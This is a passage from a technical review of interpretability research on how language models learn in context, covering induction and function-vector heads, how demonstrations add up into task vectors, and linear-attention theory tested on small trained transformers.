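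The token positions at which heads are ablated also matter. In their few-shot test, Kapl and colleagues replaced head outputs only at the last token of the prompt and at the tokens generated after it, so they would have missed any contribution an induction head makes by helping the model process the demonstrations at earlier positions. In their loss test, they replaced the outputs at every position. A fairer comparison would select both kinds of head by their causal effect and ablate them at every position.

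The induction score may also be too narrow a measure of induction, because it detects only literal copying. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes "symbolic induction heads", which continue a pattern of abstract variables instead of tokens. In an ABA pattern, the third item repeats the first, whatever the items are. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) reports that, in Gemma 2 2B, scores for this behaviour correlate at 0.82 with scores for producing function vectors. Adding a function vector to prompts without demonstrations raised accuracy from 1% to 86% on ABA patterns and from 11% to 89% on ABB patterns. With seven symbolic induction heads removed, the vector still gave 65% and 89%, so it could replace their output partly for ABA patterns and fully for ABB patterns. If FV heads perform an abstract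 kind of induction, Yin and Steinhardt's results count against literal copying but not against the broader hypothesis of Olsson and colleagues.

### Training models to copy more

Researchers can also encourage a model to form more induction heads instead of removing them. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters on natural text, or on natural text with added snippets in which 20 random tokens appeared twice. For other versions, they reversed the second copy or mixed the two kinds of snippet. The snippets were frequent at first and tapered to none by the end of training. At each size, all versions used the same amount of computation.

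In the two smaller sizes, the models trained with snippets had induction heads in earlier layers and slightly more heads with induction behaviour than the models trained only on natural text. Accuracy on 19 few-shot tasks from the function-vector literature was about the same for both. More copying therefore did not improve few-shot learning, which counts against the simplest version of the stepping-stone idea. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained only on natural text did better on these tasks. But it also had stronger induction heads in its early layers and more heads with some induction behaviour (12, compared with six in the model trained on forward copies), so the result at this size doesn't separate copying from few-shot learning.

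Sabry and Belz then removed the strongest induction heads from each model, or the same number of random heads. These are the relative changes in accuracy on the 19 tasks:

| Parameters | Natural text: induction heads removed | Natural text: random heads removed | With copy snippets: induction heads removed | With copy snippets: random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | −22.6% | +17.0% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
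| 0.5 billion | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1 billion | −19.5% | −4.0% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

Removing induction heads harmed the models trained on natural text more than those trained with the snippets, even at the sizes where the snippets had strengthened induction. Sabry and Belz conclude that making a mechanism more visible does not make the model depend on it. They suggest that the snippets produced redundant heads that can replace one another.

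Sabry and Belz did not spare heads that were also FV heads, which may explain why the table seems to conflict with the finding that induction heads matter little. Yin and Steinhardt saw a larger drop in accuracy when they did the same. The ablation that Sabry and Belz call the top 2% per layer also removed between 4% and 8% of all heads, because they removed at least one from every layer. The results for the smallest model are weak evidence about inferring a rule, because shuffling the labels in its demonstrations did not lower its accuracy.

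### Writers and cancellers

Wang's writers and cancellers have opposing effects, unlike the FV heads in the comparisons so far, which were treated as one group that supports the right answer. Wang looked for writers and cancellers among heads that respond to the labels in the demonstrations, in Pythia models with 410 million, 1 billion and 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt had four pairs of digits labelled A or B, then a fifth pair for the model to label. In one family of rules, the label depended on, for example, whether the digits add up to more than 7. In the other, it depended on whether their sum was divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7.

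Wang screened the heads by direct logit attribution, which calculates how much a head's output adds directly to the score of the right label relative to the wrong one. This misses heads that work through later components. Wang then patched the direct contribution of each candidate between prompts with the same query but different rules. Heads that moved the answer towards the one the rule required were writers, and those that moved it away were cancellers. Removing each group by setting its outputs to zero gave these accuracies on 500 new prompts per row:

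| Rules | Model | Intact | Writers removed | Cancellers removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 410M | 54.6% | 49.4% | 61.4% | 57.6% |
| Comparison | 1B | 57.6% | 41.6% | 60.0% | 45.6% |
| Comparison | 1.4B | 60.8% | 53.6% | 65.4% | 60.4% |
| Divisibility | 410M | 55.6% | 54.8% | 59.0% | 64.0% |
| Divisibility | 1B | 54.6% | 31.2% | 58.2% | 38.6% |
| Divisibility | 1.4B | 56.2% | 55.6% | 59.8% | 50.4% |

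The gains from removing cancellers come to between 12 and 34 more correct answers per row.

The intact models were not very accurate for a task with two possible labels, and some of the rules make one label much more common. If the digits and rules were equally likely, always giving the "not divisible" label would score about 71% on the divisibility rules, well above any intact model. A higher score may therefore reflect a shift towards the common label instead of closer adherence to the rule. Replacing the writers with their average outputs raised accuracy on all three divisibility rows, by 4.0 to 8.8 points, which is hard to explain if accuracy here tracks rule-following. The log-probability of the right label relative to the wrong one is better evidence for the two roles. In all six rows, both kinds of ablation lowered it when applied to the writers and raised it when applied to the cancellers.

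A head's role does not carry over to every task. In the 410M model, removing the cancellers found with the comparison rules lowered the score of the correct antonym by 1.56, so the same heads support the right answer on the antonym task. Wang calls all of them candidate function-vector heads, but did not test how much they overlap with the heads the standard search selects. That search keeps the heads with the highest positive effects, so it would tend to leave out cancellers on the tasks it uses.

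In the 410M model with comparison rules, removing the writers lowered the relative log-probability by 0.25 and removing the cancellers raised it by 0.29, but removing both left it almost unchanged. The induction heads that Yin and Steinhardt removed with little effect could include a similar mixture of heads with opposing effects.

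## How the vector is built from the examples

Function vector (FV) heads write at the final token, but the evidence for the rule is in the demonstrations earlier in the prompt. In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) traced how this evidence reaches the final token in Gemma-2 2B and found two stages. In the lower layers, the model adds information from earlier demonstrations to its representations of later ones. In the middle and upper layers, attention heads gather information from these representations at the final token.

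### Cutting the routes between positions

The experiment cuts routes between positions instead of removing heads. To cut the route from "cold" to the final arrow, the researchers replace the activations the arrow receives from the position of "cold" with activations from a prompt of random words. They do this in every layer and head at once, while all other positions still receive the normal activations. They then test a set of routes by cutting all the others and measuring the model's accuracy.

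The simplest set has three kinds of route: from each input to its own label token, from each label token to the final token, and from the query to the final token. The model then processes the demonstrations in parallel, and none of them can affect another. A larger set adds routes between neighbours, from each input to the next input and from each label token to the next. With ten demonstrations, accuracy was:

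| Task | All routes | Parallel routes only | Parallel routes plus neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a word | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Present to past | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Person to sport | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Country to capital | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.80 |
| Capitalising a word | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.94 |

Each score is based on 100 queries, so gaps of a few points mean little. But the parallel routes clearly aren't enough on the last two tasks. In the 9- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma-2, they work even less well for capitalising, with scores of 16% and 34%. They are nearly enough for country capitals in those models, with scores of 78% and 80% compared with about 90% for the intact models. How much the first stage matters therefore depends on both the task and the model.

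Bakalova and colleagues looked for the heads responsible for these routes and found that the ten strongest FV heads for each task mostly carry information from label tokens to the final token. The FV heads therefore belong to the second stage. The standard search for FV heads covers only the final token, so it misses the heads of the first stage.

The researchers also tested what the routes carry by replacing the activations that the final token reads. Activations from other correct demonstrations, such as "Panama → Panama City", did not hurt performance, so the particular words don't matter. Activations from mispaired demonstrations, such as "Canada → Beijing", made the model fail on four of the five tasks, so on those tasks the heads carry the relation between input and output. On the fifth task, naming an athlete's sport, the model kept over 90% of its accuracy with mispaired demonstrations.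 Detecting that the inputs are athletes and the outputs are sports is apparently enough for that task.

Information passed between demonstrations is mostly about the kind of input or output, and sometimes about the rule. In a capitalisation task with three demonstrations, accuracy fell from 89% to 56% when later label tokens attended to random words in place of the earlier labels, but only to 81% when they attended to capitalised words that didn't match the inputs.

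### Adding up the demonstrations

Todd and colleagues averaged each head's output over 100 prompts, which hides how the demonstrations in any one prompt combine. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, instead computed a function vector $v_p$ for each prompt $p$ by summing the outputs of the FV heads on that prompt alone. They also computed a sub-vector $s_i$ for each demonstration, by masking attention so that the final token could read only demonstration $i$ and the query. They then fitted the whole vector as a weighted sum:

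$$v_p \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, s_i$$

The fit uses the same weights $w_i$ for every prompt in a batch, so it cannot adapt to individual prompts. In Gemma-2 2B, with three or five demonstrations, the mean cosine similarity between the fitted and actual vectors was at least 0.925 (1 means the same direction). The mean $R^2$, the share of the variation in the vector's entries that the fit reproduces, was at least 0.875.

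The fitted vector also works as a function vector. When Wang and colleagues added it to prompts containing only a query, it recovered at least 97% of the actual single-prompt vector's accuracy, according to the slides for their conference talk. The single-prompt vector's accuracy may itself be well below few-shot accuracy.

A smaller test with 20 demonstrations, on two tasks and two models, gave more mixed results. Recovery ranged from 82% to 112%, and $R^2$ from 0.69 to 0.90. The lowest $R^2$ and the highest recovery came from the same setting, so a closer fit doesn't guarantee a more effective vector.

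### How much of the linearity is automatic

An attention head's output is a weighted sum by construction, so part of this result is unsurprising. Suppose a head at the final token gives a share $A_i$ of its attention to demonstration $i$ and a share $A_0$ to the query. Let $c_i$ and $c_0$ be what it would write if it attended only to one of them. Its output is

$$a = A_0c_0 + \sum_i A_i c_i$$

With everything masked except demonstration $i$ and the query, the two remaining shares rescale to add up to 1:

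$$s_i = \frac{A_0c_0 + A_ic_i}{A_0 + A_i}$$

Multiplying each $s_i$ by $A_0 + A_i$ and adding the results gives the full output, except that the query's part is counted $n$ times instead of once. If the head puts little attention on the query, the fit is automatically almost perfect.

The fit uses a single weight per position for all 20 FV heads and every prompt in the batch, although the shares $A_i$ can differ between heads and between prompts. Masking also changes the final token's state, which can change what later heads attend to.

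Wang and colleagues ran two null tests to see how well the fit would do without a real match. In the first, they shuffled the entries of the sub-vectors and flipped signs at random. Cosine similarity and $R^2$ both fell to about zero, which is an easy baseline to beat. In the second, they swapped sub-vectors between prompts, so that each function vector had to be rebuilt from another prompt's demonstrations. Cosine similarity was still often 0.80–0.85, and $R^2$ was often 0.70–0.80.

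The actual fit beats this second baseline, which is evidence that the particular demonstrations affect the vector. But most of the fit remains after the swap. The scores compare two vectors entry by entry within one prompt, so a vector that was the same for every prompt of a task could also score well. The high $R^2$ therefore comes largely from what all prompts for the task have in common, and only the gap above the baseline supports the claim that the contributions of individual demonstrations add up.

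Additivity also does not show that the demonstrations contribute independently. In the intact model, earlier heads mix some information between demonstrations before the FV heads add up the contributions. The activations at the fourth demonstration therefore contain information from the first three, and $s_4$ includes it. Wang and colleagues repeated the fit with attention between demonstrations blocked, which keeps the contributions separate, and it met the same thresholds.

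### Where a head looks and what it reads

The weights in the sum changed considerably when the demonstrations could read one another. To find out why, Wang and colleagues used the separation that Elhage and colleagues stress, between where an attention head looks and what it moves. To decide where to look, a head compares two kinds of vector, both computed from the residual stream. One is a query vector $q$ at the final token $T$ (not the query, the new input), and the other is a key $k_i$ at each position $i$ that the head can read:

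$$q = W_Q h_T, \qquad k_i = W_K h_i$$

Leaving out a scaling constant, the attention weights are

$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{q \cdot k_i}}{\sum_j e^{q \cdot k_j}}$$

An attention head outputs a weighted sum of the value vectors $v_i$, and the queries and keys affect only the weights. Raising $q \cdot k_i$ by 1 multiplies that position's weight relative to the others by $e$, or about 2.7, and leaves $v_i$ unchanged. Attending to another demonstration in a lower layer can change a label token's key, its value or both.

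### An ambiguous prompt

Changes in attention are easiest to see when some demonstrations are more informative than others. One of Wang and colleagues' tasks is to convert simplified Chinese characters to traditional ones, as in "中 → 中, 国 → 國, 龙 →". The character 中 is the same in both scripts, so the first demonstration fits both conversion and copying, while the second fits only conversion. The correct answer is 龍, but copying would give 龙.

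In the version with five demonstrations, only the second and fourth rule out copying. The table gives results for Gemma-2 2B when the demonstrations could not read one another ("isolated") and when they could ("intact"):

| Demonstration | Fits copying? | Attention, isolated | Fitted weight, isolated | Fitted weight, intact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| 2 | no | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
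| 3 | yes | 0.13 | 0.06 | −0.05 |
| 4 | no | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| 5 | yes | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.18 |

Even in isolation, the FV heads attend more to the two decisive demonstrations. The fifth demonstration has the largest fitted weight in isolation, but that weight falls by more than half in the intact model. Fitted weights are only a rough guide to each demonstration's influence, since they can be negative and don't closely follow attention. The second demonstration also has the largest weight on several ordinary tasks in the intact model, so its weight of 0.46 may partly reflect its position.

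The shift in attention is clearer in a task with English verbs. "Let → let" is ambiguous because it fits both copying and the past tense, while "make → made" is decisive because it fits only the past tense. When three of the ten demonstrations were decisive, the FV heads gave those three 32% of their attention in isolation and 61% in the intact model. A decisive demonstration received about 1.4 times as much attention as an ambiguous one in isolation and about 4.2 times as much in the intact model. In a single head, that increase would require the gap in $q \cdot k_i$ to grow by only about 1.1.

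To test whether the keys cause the preference, Wang and colleagues replaced the keys of the ambiguous demonstrations with keys from decisive demonstrations in other prompts, leaving the final token's query vector unchanged. The preference disappeared, and attention again depended mostly on position, with later demonstrations receiving more. Replacing the keys of the decisive demonstrations with keys from ambiguous ones had a similar effect.

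On ordinary tasks, by contrast, the heads spread their attention more evenly across the demonstrations when the demonstrations can attend to one another. For country capitals with ten demonstrations, the average position of the heads' attention moved from 5.98 to 5.44; an even spread would give 5.5.

Bakalova and colleagues had already found that ambiguity makes the first stage more important. When seven of the ten verbs were ambiguous, the model scored 95% intact and 56% with only the parallel routes. Adding routes between neighbouring demonstrations raised the score to 68%, and a wider set of routes raised it to 90%. The wider set included routes through separators, which had mattered little on the ordinary tasks.

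They considered two explanations. The ambiguous demonstrations might learn from the decisive ones that the task is the past tense, or the decisive ones might change in response to the ambiguous ones. To decide between them, they replaced what the final token reads at one group of demonstrations, starting from the 90% circuit:

| Demonstrations replaced | Source of the replacement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
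| Ambiguous | prompt with only ambiguous demonstrations | 0.90 |
| Ambiguous | prompt with only decisive demonstrations | 0.94 |
| Decisive | prompt with only ambiguous demonstrations | 0.02 |
| Decisive | prompt with only decisive demonstrations | 0.46 |

The last row is surprising because activations from a prompt in which every verb changes in the past tense should clearly signal the past tense, yet accuracy falls by almost half. The activations of the decisive demonstrations evidently need to reflect the presence of ambiguous ones in the prompt. The attention results suggest that, without ambiguity, the decisive demonstrations may not acquire the keys that make them stand out. This is a guess, because the replacement changed keys and values together.

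### Better routing or better content

Wang and colleagues separated the two in a two-by-two experiment. They took the final token's query vector and the keys either from the intact model or from the isolated version, in which neither the demonstrations nor the query could read one another. They made the same choice independently for the values. For each of the four combinations they built a function vector and measured its accuracy on prompts without demonstrations. With invented numbers, the results might be:

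| | Isolated values | Intact values |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated routing | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Intact routing | 0.45 | 0.55 |

Better routing adds 0.25 with isolated values and 0.30 with intact values. Better content adds 0.05 or 0.10, depending on the routing. The researchers averaged the two figures for each factor, a calculation known as the Shapley value. Writing $F$ for accuracy, with routing first, values second, and 1 for intact, the contribution of routing is

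$$\phi_{QK} = \tfrac12\big[F(1,0) - F(0,0)\big] + \tfrac12\big[F(1,1) - F(0,1)\big]$$

In the invented example this is 0.275. The contribution of content is 0.075, and the two add up to the total gain of 0.35.

They repeated the experiment for six Gemma and Llama models, ten tasks and three prompt lengths, with two placements of the decisive demonstrations in the ambiguous tasks. Counting a contribution of at least 0.05 as a gain, the results were:

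| | Ordinary tasks (90 settings) | Ambiguous tasks (180 settings) |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from routing | 37 | 146 |
| Gain from content | 17 | 56 |
| Gain from both | 12 | 53 |
| Gain from neither | 48 | 31 |

Routing helps more consistently than content, especially under ambiguity, where content alone helped in only three settings. Intact values sometimes made the vector worse. On ordinary tasks neither factor helped in more than half the settings. Gemma-2 2B is an exception, because on ordinary tasks content helped it in six of 15 settings and routing in four. That fits the finding of Bakalova and colleagues that, in this model, information about the kind of input and output moves between demonstrations.

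They also replaced the key or query vectors on the routes into the final token with ones from other prompts for the same task, and accuracy barely changed. For country capitals with ten demonstrations, it went from 80% to 81% in both cases. This is compatible with routing being important, because the replacement demonstrations were just as informative as the originals. The test shows that the heads do not give more weight to demonstrations whose inputs resemble the query, as they would if they were looking up arbitrary labels. They can still give more weight to demonstrations that show which of two rules applies.

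### What directs the attention

To test whether the final token's query vector depends on the new input, the demonstrations or both, Wang and colleagues computed it from prompts in which they had replaced one or the other, leaving the keys and values unchanged. In one ambiguous task, accuracy fell from 52% to 39% when they replaced the new input and to 19% when they replaced the demonstrations. Replacing the new input mainly reduced the total attention to the demonstrations, while replacing the demonstrations shifted attention from the decisive ones to the ambiguous ones.

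Replacing ten demonstrations could cause a larger drop than replacing one word because it changes far more of the prompt. Wang and colleagues answer that the new input matters more than the demonstrations in a capitalising task, where "Jupiter → Jupiter" is ambiguous and "indigo → Indigo" is decisive.

The model may not need to identify the rule before directing its attention. In an exploratory test on Gemma-2 2B, the researchers took query vectors from prompts whose demonstrations repeated the inputs, repeated the outputs or reversed the mapping. The resulting function vectors were often about as accurate as the originals. On most tasks, a query vector that reflects roughly the right kind of words seems to be enough.

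### Conflicting demonstrations and longer prompts

The contribution of each demonstration is easier to see in arithmetic tasks. In *Understanding In-context Learning of Addition via Activation Subspaces*, Hu, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3-8B-instruct prompts such as "5 → 12, 20 → 27, 31 →", where the rule is to add a constant $k$, here 7. Three attention heads carried most of the information about $k$. A function vector in which only these heads' outputs varied with $k$ reached 79% accuracy, compared with 87% for prompts with five demonstrations. Replacing the three heads' outputs in ordinary prompts with their averages over all values of $k$ cut accuracy to 43%.

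These heads draw mainly on the label tokens. When the demonstrations followed different rules, as in "5 → 12, 20 → 23", each label token still supplied its own difference (7 and 3). This result supports the additive account more directly than the overall fit does, because each example's contribution can be distinguished within one prompt.

When the demonstrations all agreed, the strengths of their signals were mostly negatively correlated, so when one was unusually weak, others tended to be stronger. Hu and colleagues interpret this as later demonstrations correcting errors from earlier ones. They did not test this by intervening on the earlier signals, so it remains a hypothesis. If it is right, the heads still compute a sum, but the terms depend on one another.

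A sum of conflicting signals might also produce a mixture of answers. *Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2024) gave GPT-3.5, Llama-3 70B and Qwen-1.5 72B prompts that mixed several tasks in random order, with 20 demonstrations of each, and reports that the models assigned substantial probability to the answers of at least two tasks. The probabilities were unequal even though each task had the same number of demonstrations, and in one mixture GPT-3.5 strongly favored the answer for the capital-naming task. Adding function vectors together could explain why several answers remain possible, but the later layers are nonlinear and need not preserve the proportions of the demonstrations.

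More demonstrations strengthen a mechanism that is already present with one. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* identified the heads that continue abstract patterns in Gemma-2 2B even with a single demonstration, when accuracy was only 17%. With ten demonstrations, the effect of individual heads was up to eight times as large.

The task vector also becomes more consistent. *From Compression to Expression* (2025) compared vectors from prompts of different lengths with an estimate of the vector that unlimited demonstrations would produce. With more demonstrations, the vectors varied less from prompt to prompt, and their average moved closer to this estimate. Averaging explains the lower variance, since the variance of an average of $n$ independent signals is $1/n$ of the variance of one, but it does not explain why the average moved, because averaging signals that share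 an error does not reduce that error. One possible explanation is that later demonstrations provide better signals because the model processes them with the earlier ones in context. Another is that the query receives a smaller share of the attention as the prompt grows.

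## What theory and small trained transformers predict

Nobody has a list of the tasks in a language model's training data, so it is hard to tell whether a task vector selects one of them or describes a new task. Researchers therefore train small transformers on tasks they generate themselves, such as fitting a line or predicting the rolls of a biased die. They know the rule behind every prompt and can calculate the best possible answer. Some of these models are also simple enough to analyse mathematically.

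### Weighted sums at the arrows

*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* analyses transformers with linear attention, which drops the softmax and uses the raw match scores between positions as weights. Every prompt has its own hidden matrix $W$, and the demonstrations are pairs of vectors $x_i$ and $y_i = Wx_i$. If each pair sits at one position, a single layer of linear attention predicts, up to a constant factor,

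$$\hat y = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i y_i\,(x_i \cdot x) = \frac{1}{n}\,YX^\top x$$

where $x$ is the query and the columns of $X$ and $Y$ are the demonstrated inputs and outputs. The layer weights each output by how well its input matches the query. Estimating $W$ with one step of gradient descent from zero gives the same formula.

To imitate prompts such as "hot → cold", the researchers split each demonstration into an input token, a blank arrow and an output token. They proved that the training loss has stationary points, where gradient descent would stop changing the weights, of a particular form. There, the first layer joins each input to its output and also writes a weighted sum of the demonstrations at every arrow. Up to scaling, an arrow then holds the pair

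$$\bar x = X\beta = \sum_i \beta_i x_i, \qquad \bar y = Y\beta = \sum_i \beta_i y_i$$

Because the task is linear, $\bar y = W\bar x$, so the mixture $(\bar x, \bar y)$ is itself a correct demonstration. The weights of the trained models closely matched the predicted form.

They conjecture that a task vector works the same way in a language model: injected into a prompt without demonstrations, it acts like a single one. The additive function vectors that Wang and colleagues found in language models fit the first half of this idea, the weighted sum. For the second half, the paper's results for Llama-13B allow a direct comparison. The vectors came from prompts with ten demonstrations:

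| Kind of task | One demonstration | Two demonstrations | Vector, no demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 69.5% | 78.8% | 68.8% |
| Letters and lists | 73.7% | 85.1% | 86.2% |
| Translation | 57.8% | 75.7% | 73.5% |
| Grammar and vocabulary | 56.2% | 76.8% | 85.2% |

The vector works about as well as one demonstration on knowledge tasks, slightly less well than two on translation, and better than two on the other two kinds of task. If the vector is a demonstration, it is usually a better one than a single word pair, though the comparison slightly favours the vector because its reported accuracy is from the best layer.

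### Why one demonstration cannot swap two inputs

With only the pair $(\bar x, \bar y)$ to learn from, the linear model predicts

$$\hat y \propto \bar y\,(\bar x \cdot x) = Y\beta\,(X\beta)^\top x$$

The matrix $Y\beta(X\beta)^\top$ has rank one, so every prediction is a multiple of the same vector $\bar y$. The query can change only the prediction's length or sign.

Suppose the task is to swap two perpendicular unit vectors, $e_1 \to e_2$ and $e_2 \to e_1$. If the prompt shows both demonstrations, then $YX^\top = e_2e_1^\top + e_1e_2^\top$, which performs the swap exactly. If an arrow combines them with weights $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, it holds $\bar x = \beta_1e_1 + \beta_2e_2$ and $\bar y = \beta_1e_2 + \beta_2e_1$, and the predictions are

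$$e_1 \mapsto \beta_1\bar y, \qquad e_2 \mapsto \beta_2\bar y$$

The correct answers point along $e_2$ and $e_1$, and $\bar y$ cannot lie along both. With weights of one half each, both queries get the answer $\tfrac14(e_1 + e_2)$, a tie between the right output and the wrong one. No other rank-one matrix does better. The outputs of a rank-one matrix are all multiples of one vector, so if it maps $x$ to $y$ and $y$ back to $x$, then $y = cx$ for some number $c$. Then $x = cy = c^2x$, so $c$ is 1 or −1, and the task is either copying or changing the sign.

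### Bijection tests in Llama

The researchers turned the swap into a test for language models by combining a task with its reverse. In "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →", the model has to change the case of each letter, whichever case it starts in. They call these bijection tasks. With ten demonstrations, Llama-7B had the following accuracies:

| Task | Forward: demonstrations | Forward: vector | Both directions: demonstrations | Both directions: vector |
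|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowercase to uppercase | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Present to gerund | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| Singular to plural | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| English to Italian | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| Present to past | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.52 | 0.33 |

The letter task gives the clearest result. The model is perfect with demonstrations and close to chance with the vector. With the vector, it usually names the right letter but gets the case wrong about half the time. In the last row, the model also fails about half the time with demonstrations, so the vector is not the only problem. Vectors did well on copying letters (0.98) and antonyms (0.73, compared with 0.83 for demonstrations), which are each their own reverse.

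The paper presents these results as confirmation of the rank-one limit, with copying as the case $x = y$ and antonyms as the case $x = -y$. But taken literally, the limit rules out far more than swaps. The outputs of a rank-one map all lie on one line, so such a map could not copy 26 different lowercase letters or capitalize them, yet the vector capitalizes letters with 91% accuracy. The real model must be computing something more complex than the formula, most likely using information about letters in its later layers.

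There is a simpler explanation for the failures. If the dummy query in the prompt that supplies the vector is "D", the state at the final arrow may encode "to lowercase" instead of "change the case", and the vector will then fail on every lowercase query. This would also give about 50% accuracy, and it would explain why copying and antonyms still work, since they need the same instruction in both directions. Sorting the errors by whether the dummy and the new query had the same case would help separate the two explanations.

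When an extracted vector fails, another vector might still work. Yang (2026) reports in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* that vectors trained directly perform better than extracted ones. But Tikhonov and colleagues found that a single vector fails on some natural tasks too, not only on swaps.

If a task vector acts as a single demonstration, injecting several should help more than injecting one. The researchers compared injecting a different task vector at every arrow of a few-shot prompt with injecting one at only the last arrow. With four demonstrations, average accuracy in Llama-13B was 81.5% without injection, 84.7% with one vector and 85.6% with five. On bijection tasks, the figures were 67.2%, 70.4% and 72.5%. In Pythia-12B, the extra vectors raised the average by only 0.3 points. Because these prompts still contained ordinary demonstrations, which already allow a map of higher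 rank, the gain provides little evidence about the rank-one limit. Testing that limit would require injecting several vectors into a prompt with no demonstrations.

### What separates the theorem from a language model

Several assumptions make the mathematics tractable:

- There is no softmax and there are no MLPs, so the model has nowhere to store facts such as capital cities.
- The inputs and outputs occupy separate dimensions, and the proof restricts the weight matrices to a form that respects this. A further theorem, for prompts without arrows, drops the separation.
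- Every arrow can read the whole prompt, including later demonstrations. In a language model only the last arrow sees everything, which the researchers think is why the extra vectors helped so little.
- The theorem shows that suitable stationary points exist, and does not show that training always reaches them.

The arrows also add little to the linear model's performance, since models trained with and without them reached about the same loss. The researchers show that the weighted sums reduce the loss if training randomly deletes tokens, because the arrows then serve as backup copies of the demonstrations. They suggest that position encodings and normalisation disturb real models in a similar way. The version of the linear model with attention restricted to earlier tokens predicts that later demonstrations count for more. In a language model, changing a later demonstration did alter the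 task vector more than changing an earlier one.

The researchers also reproduced task vectors in the linear model itself, where an injected vector performed about as well as one ordinary demonstration. They tested this only on rank-one matrices $W$, which define the tasks that a single demonstration can in principle convey.

### Training small models on regression

In *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained small versions of GPT-2 from scratch, keeping the softmax and the MLPs. In their main task, each prompt has a hidden list of six weights $w$, and the output for an input $x$ is the number $w \cdot x$. Each prompt starts with a placeholder token $z$, then alternates inputs and outputs with no arrow between them. They copied the state at an output token, which cannot depend on the next query, onto the placeholder of a new prompt, $[z, x_{\text{test}}]$.

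In a model with three layers, the vector gave a mean squared error of about 0.25, compared with about 1.2 for a model with no information about the task. Full demonstrations gave a somewhat lower error. The vector worked best when extracted from the second layer. Extraction also needed many prompts for the same task. Yang and colleagues used 50, and a vector extracted from only one was useless.

Deeper models had weaker task vectors. In models with five or six layers, no single layer held a usable vector, although the models still learned from demonstrations. Yang and colleagues suggest that a deeper model can solve the regression directly from all the examples in one pass, without needing to store an intermediate estimate of $w$. Wider models also had weaker vectors on regression, but a wider model had clearer vectors on a task with only nine possible rules, of the form $ax + b$ modulo 1,000.

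The number of demonstrations had a similar effect. In some models the vector was clearest after about four examples, just before accuracy stopped improving, and became unusable as the prompt grew. This may be because later tokens can attend to many earlier examples and no longer depend on one summary. An experiment supports this explanation. When each token could attend only to the last three, five or seven positions, the vector stayed usable throughout the prompt, though accuracy with demonstrations fell slightly.

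The prompt format mattered most. When Yang and colleagues put arrows between inputs and outputs, as in Hendel and colleagues' prompts, four extraction methods all failed to find task information in them. This does not necessarily contradict the linear theory, which places the weighted sums at the arrows. The theory also implies that arrows lower the loss only if something disrupts the other tokens, so the transformers may not have learned to use them. Yang and colleagues make the plausible but untested proposal that language models gather the task at an arrow because they have learned from ordinary text what an arrow means.

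They also found a way to create a task vector where training alone does not. They added a second term to the loss:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Big[\ell\big(M(P_i),\, f(x_{i+1})\big) + \ell\big(M([z, x_{\text{test}}];\, h_i^{\,l}),\, f(x_{\text{test}})\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the usual error on the next answer, given a prompt $P_i$ with $i$ demonstrations. The second is the error when the model $M$ is given only a new query and the state vector $h_i^{\,l}$, taken from layer $l$ at the $i$-th example. In models with eight layers, ordinary training left this vector close to useless. When the second term was added at a middle or late layer, the vector worked almost as well as demonstrations, and accuracy with demonstrations stayed about the same.

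The eight-layer result shows that a transformer can learn in context without encoding the task in a single vector, but having such a vector can still help. On the modulo task, models trained with the extra term adapted better than ordinary models when the rule changed partway through a prompt. But they were less robust when the researchers tripled the regression weights.

### An attention output that selects the task

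In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) traced a complete circuit for a task vector in a two-layer model. Each task is a Markov chain, a table of probabilities for moving from any of ten states to any other. The model reads a sequence from one of $K$ chains and predicts the next state.

If $K$ is small, the model memorises the chains and uses the sequence to identify the right one. The first attention layer and MLP turn each pair of neighbouring states into a vector $\lambda(s_{i-1}, s_i)$. The second attention layer averages these vectors over the sequence, and the second MLP combines the average with the current state $s_n$ to make the prediction:

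$$v = \frac{\lambda(s_0, s_1) + \lambda(s_1, s_2) + \dots + \lambda(s_{n-1}, s_n)}{n}, \qquad \text{prediction} = g(s_n, v)$$

The average $v$ is the task vector, and $g$ is the function that the second MLP computes. When the researchers patched this attention output from a sequence generated by chain B into a sequence from chain A, the model predicted the next state from A's current state with B's probabilities. A function vector does something similar in a language model. In both cases, the output of attention sets the task, and later components apply it to an input that reaches them separately.

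The MLP in the first layer is essential. If $\lambda$ were linear, the average would depend only on how often each state occurs, not on which state follows which. An analysis of attention heads alone would miss this step.

With more than about 94 chains, the model first learned a different method, in which an induction head looked up earlier occurrences of the current state and counted what had followed them. This method also works for chains outside the training set. If there were no more than an estimated 7,000 chains, the model later switched to memorising them. Gibson and colleagues attribute this limit mainly to the second MLP, which has to recover a whole table of probabilities from the vector. In a simplified version of the circuit, removing one hidden layer from this MLP cut the number of chains it could handle by a factor of ten.

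### A posterior over the training tasks

The vector could describe the observed transitions, or it could encode the posterior, the probability that each known chain produced them. Linear probes suggest that it encodes the posterior. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (Yan, Yang and Zhong, 2026) tested the same idea more directly, with three training tasks at a time, using biased dice, linear regression and Markov chains.

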